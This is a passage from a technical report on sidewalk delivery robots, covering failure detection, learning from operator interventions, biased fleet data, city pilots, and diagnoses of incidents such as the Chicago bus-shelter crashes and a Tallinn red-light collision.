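if the stretches are independent. To get this down to 5% per delivery, the rate per stretch has to be about 0.18%, which takes around 550 successful stretches to calibrate. The higher threshold will also delay some genuine alarms and prevent others. But each false alarm takes up an operator's time and leaves a robot standing still, possibly on a kerb ramp. The 5% guarantee also doesn't carry over to a new city, where conditions differ from those in the calibration runs, so the company should recalibrate with successful runs from the fourth stage of the launch.

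### Confident mistakes

STAC can't detect a policy that is consistently wrong. In tests where most failures were of this kind, it caught only 44% of them.

A policy can be confidently wrong because training improves its accuracy on the training data but doesn't control its confidence elsewhere. Suppose a detector measures one image feature, *x*, and calculates the probability that the path is clear as 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). If *x* was around 1 for clear paths in the training data, the detector gives them a probability of about 88%. A surface unlike any in that data, with *x* = 3, gets 99.8%. Comparing several copies of a policy may not reveal the error either, because copies trained on the same recordings can learn the same shortcut and agree. A robot that mistakes a glass pane for open sidewalk could plan the same straight path every time, and its STAC score would stay low.

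Agia therefore paired STAC with a vision-language model, which assesses from video whether the robot is making progress. Together they caught 93% of the failures in the same tests, with a 7% increase in false alarms. In the chair trial they caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. But the model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to respond, and in that time a sidewalk robot travels about 17 metres. Such a model could help when a robot is stuck, but it would be too slow to prevent a collision.

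Remote operators are also better at catching slow problems than sudden ones. An operator can see that a robot has turned into a driveway or is waiting on a ramp. But if the video delay and the operator's reaction take 1.8 seconds in total (a guess), the robot travels more than two metres before it responds. The operator also can't see a person outside the camera's view or glass that doesn't show up in the video. Zhou writes that Coco's operators can step in when a robot meets an uncertain or ambiguous situation. If an operator supervises several robots and relies on alarms to decide which one to watch, mistakes that a robot makes with high confidence will get the least attention.

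### Learning from interventions

Two methods from Zhou's group at UCLA, PVP4Real and PPL, turn interventions into training data. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained robots with PVP4Real while a person watched with a joystick and took over whenever necessary. The method trains a second network to score each possible movement. The person's movements get a target score of +1, and the robot's movements that the person overrode get −1. The remaining movements have no fixed target, and their scores depend on what comes next:

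score now = γ × best score available in the next scene

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A movement that leads to a scene with good options therefore gets a good score too. The policy learns to choose high-scoring movements while staying close to what the person did.

The researchers used this method to train a Coco robot from scratch in a 20-metre corridor with obstacles and pedestrians. Training took about seven minutes of supervision. For comparison, they trained another policy by imitation alone on about the same amount of human driving. Each success rate below comes from 20 trials.

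| Task | Imitation alone | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 25% | 100% |
| Pass obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Pass a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stop for someone who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

Peng and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot to follow a person in an empty car park. In the test, it followed every sharp turn, although nobody had made one during training. The imitation policy failed every time. They suspect that imitation learning in the corridor overfitted to pixel values that change with the lighting. They seem to have tested the corridor policy only where they trained it, so the results show that a robot can learn quickly from interventions, but not that it can use what it learned in another building.

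PVP4Real requires the person to watch constantly and anticipate what the robot will do. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) makes this easier by showing the person the robot's predicted path for the next second. The person can then take over before anything goes wrong, but this leaves few examples of dangerous situations in the data. The paper's method, PPL, compensates by also applying each correction to the next few predicted positions. It trains the policy to prefer the person's movement over its own at each of those positions, much as preference tuning did for FlowPilot.

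Extending a correction over more steps covers more dangerous situations but makes the correction less likely to be right, because steering left may be right now but wrong half a second later. In a driving simulator, PPL learned fastest when it extended corrections over four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

With people supervising a simulated car for 10,000 steps, PPL reached a success rate of 76% on unfamiliar roads, compared with 46% for PVP, the predecessor of PVP4Real. The people had to drive for 29% of the steps with PPL and 49% with PVP. A car trained only to imitate 20,000 steps of human driving never reached the destination. In a separate test with a program as the supervisor, PPL's success rate fell from 81% to 42% without the preferences.

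Cai and colleagues tested PPL only in simulation and assumed that the supervisor always knows the right correction. One version predicted the path as if everyone else stood still and did almost as well as the full method, with 78%. Assuming that everyone else stands still may work less well on a crowded sidewalk.

### How fleet data can mislead

Operators correct only the problems they notice. PVP4Real treats movements that nobody interrupts as acceptable, which makes sense when one attentive person watches one robot. Suppose a fleet's operators notice 90% of wrong turns but only 10% of the times a robot blocks a wheelchair user. From 100 cases of each, the policy gets 90 corrections for wrong turns and 10 for blocking. The other 90 blocking cases enter the data as acceptable driving. A company can look for such cases by having people review a random sample of uninterrupted driving.

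Training on interventions also teaches the policy the operators' habits, such as waiting for pedestrians to move. The operators then have less reason to intervene, and the falling number of interventions looks like progress. The number can also fall because operators are busier or trust the robots more, so the company should stage problems and measure how often operators miss them.

Dropping difficult routes distorts the data further. Suppose a company has made 1,000 deliveries in each of two districts. The robot fails in 4% of deliveries in the easy district and 12% in the hard one, and a district's failure rate halves each time its total deliveries quadruple. The company has 15,000 more deliveries to make.

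| Next 15,000 deliveries | Easy district | Hard district | Average of districts served |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the easy district | 1.0% | 12% | 1.0% |
| 12,000 easy, 3,000 hard | 1.1% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| Half in each | 1.4% | 4.1% | 2.7% |

If the company drops the hard district, its average failure rate falls from 8% to 1%, but the robot is as bad there as before. Making 3,000 of the deliveries in the hard district would halve the failure rate there and barely hurt performance in the easy district, but the company would report a worse average. In reality, the robot might improve a little in the hard district even without deliveries there, because some of what it learns in one district probably helps in the other, but nobody would know. A company should always publish failure rates by district.

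Pedestrians may also change as they get used to robots. CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots* quotes Josh Robertson, who started a petition against Chicago's robots, as saying that when he met one, "we instinctively got out of its way". After a year, people like him might learn that the robots stop for them, and no longer bother to step aside. If the share of pedestrians who step aside falls from 95% to 80%, the share who rely on the robot to yield rises from 5% to 20%, and the same robot would have four times as many conflicts. A company should therefore test its policy on recent recordings from each city and repeat its staged encounters every few months.

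This report cites no published measurements of these problems from delivery fleets, but each problem follows from how the methods use the data.

### Detecting unfair treatment and relearning

*From Learning to Relearning* (Hurtado, Londoño and Valada, 2021) proposes that robots use their own records to detect and correct unfair behaviour. The robot logs its encounters, including its speed, its distance from people and any collisions. A program sorts similar encounters into clusters, then measures how strongly each cluster is associated with a characteristic such as age, gender, race or disability. If the association exceeds a threshold, the program raises an alarm or subtracts a penalty from the reward, and the policy trains again with the new reward.

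Suppose one cluster contains 200 encounters in which the robot blocked someone for more than five seconds, and ten of them involved wheelchair users. That is 5% of the cluster, compared with 0.2% of all encounters if one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, and a 25-fold difference would be a good reason to investigate. Some differences are justified, though. The researchers accept that a robot may change its speed near older people, but not that it should do so because of someone's race.

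They also point to an existing model that sets the size of people's personal space partly by gender. Its rules never let a robot enter the nearer zone around a woman. A guide robot using this model might stay so far from women that it loses contact with them.

Hurtado and colleagues worked through three imagined cases: a cleaning robot and a guide robot in a shopping mall, and a robot delivering medicine in a hospital. They tested none of this on a real robot, and the paper has no results on how reliably clustering detects unfairness or whether retraining reduces it. Penalizing differences between groups could also backfire, because a robot can remove the difference by blocking everyone equally.

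The method also requires data on who belongs to which group. The researchers acknowledge that this information is rarely available, and suggest that unusual clusters could prompt a closer look without it. Collecting it from passers-by would raise privacy problems. In October 2026, CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* reported on two class actions that accuse the companies of illegally collecting biometric information. Volunteers in staged encounters can give consent, so they are a better source of labels. For now, companies would do better to use clustering to alert human reviewers than to retrain the policy automatically, especially since careless use of corrections made FlowPilot leave the sidewalk more often.

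### Chicago's pilot

Cities can also stage a launch by limiting where and how long robots operate. Mayor Lori Lightfoot introduced Chicago's Personal Delivery Device Pilot Program to the City Council in 2022. The Department of Business Affairs and Consumer Protection licensed Coco in November 2024, and Serve launched in September 2025. The department manages the terms with the Department of Transportation, which wants to learn whether robots can safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". The pilot can't continue past May 2027 unless the Council acts.

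Crash counts alone can't show whether the robots meet that standard. Complaints to 311, the city's non-emergency number, could provide some of the missing evidence if the city counts those about robots separately. Like interventions, complaints cover only the problems that somebody noticed and reported. The city would also need to know how far the robots drove in each area. Ten complaints over 500 km is five times the rate of 40 over 10,000 km.

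Local politicians help decide where the robots go. Daniel La Spata, alderman for the 1st Ward, asked residents whether Coco and Serve should expand there. He received more than 750 responses, and nearly 84% strongly disagreed with sharing the sidewalks with robots, according to CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority*. (The headline places the opposition in Lakeview East, but the survey was about the 1st Ward.) People chose whether to respond, so the figure may not match the share of all residents who object. Coco said it would stay within its existing area.

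La Spata let Coco keep its existing area on the east side of the ward, although Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* describes the outcome as a ban. His office had earlier barred Serve from the ward temporarily. The decision gives residents a say and prevents the companies from recording the rest of the ward. If another ward with similar streets later admits the robots, the companies will have less relevant data for training them.

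Glendale, California, set tighter limits. Butcher reports in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* that the city council approved a one-year pilot with two operators, each limited to 30 robots. The city can cancel the agreements with 30 days' notice, even if the companies haven't broken them. The cap limits the harm from a mistake like the one in Lincoln Park, and the short notice period lets the city act on bad results before the pilot ends.

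As of October 2026, Chicago's pilot was still due to expire in May 2027. Before the Council decides whether to extend it, the city could ask both companies to report interventions, blocked ramps and distance driven in each ward, including wards where they have cut back service.

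## Diagnosing failures on the street

Some failures will get through even a careful launch, and the company then has to find out why. When a robot fails in a new city, it is tempting to blame the city, but a faulty sensor or an operator's bad decision can look the same on video. An engineer who wants to know whether distribution shift was responsible can ask four questions:

1. Was the condition rare in the training data?
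2. Does the failure recur under that condition and vanish without it?
3. Which part failed: a sensor, the model, the map, a rule or the operator?
4. Would the same thing have happened in the home city?

### Answering the four questions

To answer question 1, the engineer searches the training data for the condition and counts the separate places where it appears, since a thousand images may all show the same bus shelter. Rarity alone is weak evidence that the condition caused the failure, because every failure has something unusual about it if one looks hard enough. A condition may also appear in many failures just because it is common on the robots' routes. If a fleet's robots spend 75% of their time near bus shelters, about nine of its twelve collisions would happen there even if shelters didn't make collisions more likely.

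Answering question 2 requires an experiment. The engineer tests the same robot and software version in the condition again, then changes only that condition. If the robot fails in 20% of runs under the original condition, 14 runs give a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails in 1%, the engineer needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance, and ten runs without a failure rule out almost nothing. Replaying the recorded sensor data through the software, with edits such as darker images, takes less work. But a replay is an open-loop test, so it stops being realistic as soon as the robot would have moved differently than it did in the recording.

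To find which part failed, the engineer follows the log through the software in order. If the raw data contain no trace of the obstacle, the sensors failed. If there is a trace but the detector didn't list an object, the model failed. If the software put the obstacle or the robot in the wrong place, the map or the positioning system is the likely cause. If all of that was right and the robot kept going, the engineer should look at the rules, the policy, and whoever was in control. A replay can confirm the diagnosis. For example, if the software stops the robot when the engineer adds a missing detection by hand, the missed detection caused the failure, though other parts may have failed too.

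Question 4 keeps the engineer from blaming the new city for a weakness the robot already had. If the home city has just as many glass walls and the robot drives into them just as often, the move did not cause the collisions. If the home city has hardly any, the engineer can retrain a copy of the model with recordings from the new city, since local data can correct overfitting to an environment. Retraining will not help if the sensors record no trace of the glass.

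### Two bus shelters in Chicago

In March 2026, two robots from competing companies drove through the glass of Chicago bus shelters within two days. Serve's robot broke a shelter near Racine and Grand avenues, in West Town, at about 4 p.m. on 22 March. Coco's broke one near Larrabee Street and North Avenue at about 8:30 a.m. on 24 March. Both times it was cloudy and about 35°F (2°C). These details come from *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), a newspaper article reposted by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab. Popular Science dates the first crash to Monday, 23 March, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) gives Sunday, 22 March, based on reports from the time.

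Serve said that all three of the robot's sensor systems missed the glass at the same time, according to Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robot apologizes in new bus shelter ad after shattering glass* (2026). Serve's chief executive, Kashani, added that the glass was hard to see even in the robot's own video. Coco at first called its crash "rare" and "isolated" and opened an internal investigation, Government Technology reported. Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations, later said that muted light had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect and that a remote operator had chosen to steer around one of the shelter's posts by going through the shelter. He said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction".

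That is consistent with the sensors missing the glass. A working camera can still fail to show a clean pane in dull light, which is a limit of the sensor rather than a fault. Replacing the camera with another of the same kind would fix a fault but not this limit.

**Was the condition rare?** Neither company has published how many glass shelters its training data contain. Coco had been in Chicago since late 2024 and Serve since September 2025, so their robots must have passed many of them. Clean glass in dull light may have been much rarer. Vijay Kumar, Penn's dean of engineering, suggested that shelters collect dirt and snow over the winter, which makes the glass easier to detect until a rainstorm washes it clean. He also mentioned changes in light and reflections, and he prefaced his explanation with "Hard to know, but I'm willing to bet".

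Chicago's weather records could show whether it rained shortly before the crashes. But the glass presumably had no winter dirt on it in September either, when Serve's robots arrived, so if clean glass were enough to cause a crash, there should have been some in the autumn too. Kumar's suggestion could still be right if Serve retrained its detector on winter recordings and the detector came to rely on dirt as a sign of glass. That shortcut would fail when the weather changed, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

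The timing is modest evidence for a common cause such as the weather. If each company had one such crash at a random moment in the roughly 180 days when both were operating in Chicago, the chance of the two crashes falling within two days of each other would be 1 − (178/180)², or about 2%. But people only thought to ask about this coincidence after it had happened, so it is weaker evidence than the 2% suggests.

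Neither company has published a test of whether the failure recurs. An attendant could easily run one without breaking anything by pushing the robot, with its motors off, toward a shelter and recording how far away it is when each sensor first detects the pane. Repeating this with clean and dirty glass, each in bright and dull light, would test Kumar's suggestion. If dirt matters, the robot should detect the dirty pane from further away than the clean one in the same light.

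Serve's account explains why the robot didn't stop, but not why it was heading for the glass. In the videos that Popular Science describes, the robot had driven almost halfway past the shelter before suddenly veering toward it. Its route planner may have mistaken the space behind the glass for an open path, or the robot may have misjudged its own position. An operator could also have steered it, though Serve's robots largely drive themselves. Reuters' December 2026 reporting suggests that Serve still used hand-coded navigation logic at the time, so if the planner caused the turn, the fault was probably in a rule rather than a learned policy.

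According to Coco, the operator chose the turn and the sensors didn't prevent it. Some people on social media suspected that Niantic's positioning system, which Coco had announced less than two weeks earlier, had caused the crash. Coco told Popular Science that it was still integrating the system and that the cause had nothing to do with locating the robot. The robot's log would settle this by showing where the robot estimated it was just before the crash.

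Even the time of Coco's crash is uncertain. According to CBS News' *Second delivery robot crashes into bus shelter, this time in Old Town*, a viewer spotted the robot just before 4 p.m., more than seven hours after the time in the other report. The sun was well up behind the clouds at both times, so "muted" can only mean the light was flat. Flat light could still matter because it produces fewer of the bright reflections that make glass visible.

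**Would it have happened at home?** Both companies developed their robots in Los Angeles, which has many glass doors and shop fronts. Hansen said this was Coco's first incident of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries, which suggests that the combination of conditions is rare everywhere. It doesn't show that Coco's robots detect glass better in Los Angeles. An operator who mistook a clean pane for an opening in Chicago would probably make the same mistake in Los Angeles in the same light.

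Distribution shift may therefore have contributed to Serve's crash, if its detector's training data included too little clean glass in dull light. It is unlikely to have been the main cause of Coco's. All the technical explanations come from the companies, and neither has published its logs.

### When three sensors fail together

Kashani compared Serve's sensors to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but when one sensor misses something, the others usually catch it. How well this works depends on whether the holes line up. Suppose each of three sensors misses 1% of obstacles. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same obstacle is

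0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. If the same clear glass defeats all three and accounts for nearly all of their misses, the chance is close to 1%, which is about 10,000 times higher.

Most real systems will be somewhere in between. Let *c* be the share of each sensor's misses that come from a cause common to all three. Then

P(all three miss) ≈ 0.01·*c* + (0.01·(1 − *c*))³

If the shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each sensor's misses (*c* = 10%), this comes to about 0.1%, or one obstacle in a thousand. The second term, for independent misses, is less than one in a million, so nearly all of the risk still comes from the shared cause.

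Clear glass is a good candidate for a shared cause of lidar and stereo camera failures. Ashish Deelip Ghatge, a robotics engineer at Zupt, told The Food Institute that lidar pulses either pass through glass or bounce off it as they would off a mirror, so the sensor gets no return signal. Stereo cameras judge distance by matching details between two images, and a clear pane has no details to match.

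Sound doesn't pass through glass the way light does, so ultrasonic sensors have different weaknesses from sensors that rely on light. Malakhi Hopkins, a PhD student in Kumar's laboratory, is developing an ultrasonic sensor to detect glass. Some delivery robots already carry ultrasonic sensors, including Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia (The Inquirer, 2026). Serve hasn't specified which three sensor systems missed the shelter. If one was ultrasonic, the pane may have stood at an angle that reflected the sound away from the robot.

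Adding a mediocre sensor that fails for different reasons from the existing ones helps more than adding an excellent sensor that shares their weaknesses. Suppose a robot has three cameras that all need texture to judge distance, and all miss the same 1% of obstacles. A fourth camera with the same limitation would still leave 1% of obstacles undetected, while a different sensor that independently misses 5% would reduce that to 0.05%.

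Without waiting for a crash, a company can measure how often its sensors miss the same object. It can look up where the bus shelters are and check what each sensor recorded whenever a robot passed one. Suppose each of three sensors missed the pane in 5% of 300 passes. If the misses were independent, there would be only about a 4% chance of all three missing it in even one pass. If all three missed it in six passes, they share a weakness.

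Crash counts would be a poor measure of how often the sensors miss glass, because a robot that drives past an undetected pane doesn't break anything. Serve started with 50 robots in Chicago. If each passed 20 shelters a day for 180 days (a guess), they made 180,000 passes with one known crash. The sensors may have missed the glass thousands of times before a robot turned toward it.

### What the companies changed

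Serve began slowing its robots near bus shelters. It also said it had improved how its software interprets glass and was updating its next hardware. Halving a robot's speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, which reduces the damage. A slower robot also has more time to detect the glass, which helps if the glass is visible from some angles but not if all three sensors miss it in every image.

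The rule depends on the robot identifying that it is near a shelter, presumably from a map or from parts that are easier to detect, such as the roof and posts. It doesn't help with a glass screen around a restaurant terrace. The rule also makes the other changes harder to judge. If no robot hits a shelter for a year, the reason could be that the software has become better at detecting glass or that the robots now pass it slowly. Serve can tell the two apart by comparing what the old and new software detect in the same recordings.

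Coco told its operators never to drive through a bus shelter, however clear the way looks, and gave them more training. This addresses the decision that directly caused the crash, but the sensors still have difficulty with glass, and a glass door could fool another operator. Software that refuses to drive the robot through a mapped shelter would be more dependable than a rule for operators, as long as the map is right.

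### The goat and the traffic jam

A pet goat stopped a Serve robot in Los Angeles. Lichtenberg reports that Burk Chun called the goat a "long tail problem", meaning a case too rare for the training data to cover. The robot was in its home city, so the answer to question 4 rules out overfitting to another city.

The robot probably froze partly because Serve's robots follow a rule to stop whenever the system is uncertain. Missing training data may explain why it was uncertain, but adding pictures of goats would help only with goats. An engineer could test the robot with other unfamiliar obstacles, such as a large stuffed toy or a rolled-up carpet. If it freezes in front of all of them, the company should change how it responds to uncertainty, for example by having it back away slowly or call an operator sooner. Stopping for the goat was safe. The only public account of the incident is one anecdote,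 without a date or a log.

The cluster of Coco robots that blocked a Chicago sidewalk at the end of August is a different kind of failure. Coco said the robots were back to normal within minutes, and that it had since fixed the routing behaviour and added safeguards (statement quoted in full in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026). If a deployment error sent several robots the same way at once, the same thing could have happened in any city, and more training data wouldn't have prevented it.

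Coco's explanation covers why the robots were in the same place but not why they got stuck there. Each robot may have treated the others as pedestrians and waited for them to move. A policy trained mostly on recordings of robots driving alone would have few examples of what to do in a group. The engineer could repeat the faulty reroute with one robot, then with five. If the five can get past one another, the routing error alone caused the jam, perhaps by sending more robots than the sidewalk could hold. If they can't, the policy also needs improvement.

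A similar jam can have a different cause. Global Estonian's *First robot traffic jam recorded in Estonia* describes Starship's robots getting stuck in Tallinn after unusually heavy snow. If Coco's robots had got stuck in January, an investigator might easily have blamed the snow and missed the software error.

### Jersey City and Palo Alto

In October 2025, an Avride delivery robot working for Uber Eats collided with a cyclist in Jersey City. NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's resource centre for cycling and walking, reports that the crash happened in an on-street bike lane and left the cyclist with a concussion and a broken clavicle. The robot appeared to leave immediately, and a bystander stopped it. The centre gives neither a cause for the crash nor an explanation from Avride, only the company's general claim that its robots handle most challenges without continuous oversight.

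There are at least three plausible causes. The robot may not have detected the cyclist, perhaps because a parked car was in the way. It may have detected him but misjudged his speed. Or its route may have taken it into the bike lane when it should have stayed out. Speed matters more in a bike lane than on a sidewalk. In the two seconds a robot might take to clear the lane, someone on foot covers less than three metres, but a cyclist at 20 km/h covers 11. A robot that had learned mainly from encounters with pedestrians could therefore wait too long to react to a bike. This would be distribution shift between kinds of street user rather than between cities.

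The robot's log could distinguish these explanations, and a court may eventually see it. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, July 2026) reported that a New Jersey man planned to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company after a robot allegedly struck him on his bike.

An older case shows how witnesses' accounts can conflict with a robot's log. In July 2016 a K5 security robot, made by the Californian company Knightscope, collided with a 16-month-old boy while patrolling a shopping centre in Palo Alto. His parents said that the robot, which weighed about 300 pounds, knocked him down and ran over his foot. Knightscope said that the robot veered to avoid him, that he ran backward into it, and that it then stopped. According to the company, its sensors registered no vibration and its motors did not report the fault that hitting an obstacle would have caused.

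Knightscope presented the lack of a sensor alert as evidence that the robot hadn't driven over anything, but there would also have been no alert if the sensors couldn't detect a toddler's foot under a robot of that weight. Driving the robot over a soft dummy foot would have shown which explanation was more likely. Either way, overfitting to a distant city is an unlikely cause, because Knightscope was based in Mountain View, the next town. Young children's movements may still have been rare in the data its engineers used, but nothing the company published about the case shows whether they were.

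### The red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot drove onto a crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit it, and standing passengers fell. Up to nine passengers were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). An audit of how the robot behaves around pedestrians would have missed this danger, because standing bus passengers don't appear in any count of a robot's encounters.

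El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* lists several causes given by Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo. He said that it was dark, that a lit billboard stood behind the traffic lights, and that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position. He also said that the light sensor hadn't worked properly and that the absence of approaching vehicles may have influenced the robot's decision.

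The remark about vehicles suggests that the robot may be using a shortcut. When pedestrians have a green light, the cars in front of them have usually stopped, so an empty road predicts a green light fairly well. A robot that relies on this will cross on red when the road is empty, even if a bus is about to arrive. Engineers could test for the shortcut by replaying the recording with approaching cars added, or with the billboard switched off. If the robot waits when cars are added, it was using the traffic to help it read the signal.

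Aaviksoo's reference to the light sensor is less clear. It could mean a broken sensor, which would be a fault in one robot. AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies* describes the problem as lighting affecting how the robot recognizes traffic lights, which could affect the whole fleet. Sending a second robot to the same spot after dark, with an attendant to hold it back, would show which explanation is right.

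Aaviksoo said in Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026) that Starship's robots had already passed this crossing more than 4,000 times. The company's main engineering office is in Estonia, so this is about as close to a home street as a robot can get. But not all of those crossings were in the dark with the billboard lit. If only 200 were, the failure rate in those conditions was one in 200, which is much worse than one in 4,000.

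The date may matter too, because Europe's clocks had gone back an hour the day before. At 6 p.m. on the previous Friday, the sun had only just set in Tallinn, while on Monday it had been down for more than an hour. A fleet that delivers dinner at the same time every day meets a sudden change in light each October, even in the same city. The robots have worked through earlier winters, so the clock change can't be the whole explanation.

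The transport company said the robot then drove off, but Starship said its data showed the robot waiting at the roadside for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. That register of robot incidents bases the case on press reports alone and links to no police or court document. Starship has announced software changes and routed its robots away from the junction while it investigates. The rerouting protects people for now, but the company will have to test a robot there after dark to know whether the changes work.

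### From visible signs to causes

An investigator should first rule out human interference. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes people across the United States kicking and toppling delivery robots, and a robot with a bent sensor may fail even on a street where it has worked well before. The robot's visible behavior can then narrow down the possible causes, but each behavior has more than one.

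| Visible sign | Likely causes | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | an unfamiliar object; a rule that stops the robot whenever it is uncertain; a lost connection or a broken part | Remove the object. If the robot stays frozen, check the connection and hardware. If it moves, try other unfamiliar objects: freezing at all of them points to the rule. |
| Confident collision | the sensors recorded no trace of the obstacle; the detector missed it; an operator was steering | Look at the raw data and the control log for the last few seconds. Then enter the missing detection by hand and replay the recording to see whether the robot stops. |
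| Stand-off, in which the robot and a person, or several robots, wait for each other | a policy that has learned to wait; the wrong passing side for the city; a routing error that sends robots to the same place | Stage the encounter with one robot and one person, who passes on the left and then on the right. If both go smoothly, repeat it with several robots. |
| Repeated operator calls at one spot | a street feature that is rare in the data; an outdated map; poor reception; an alarm that is too sensitive | Send the robot to the same feature on other streets. If the calls continue there, suspect the model or the alarm, and have someone review whether the calls were needed. If they stop, check the map and reception at the original spot. |
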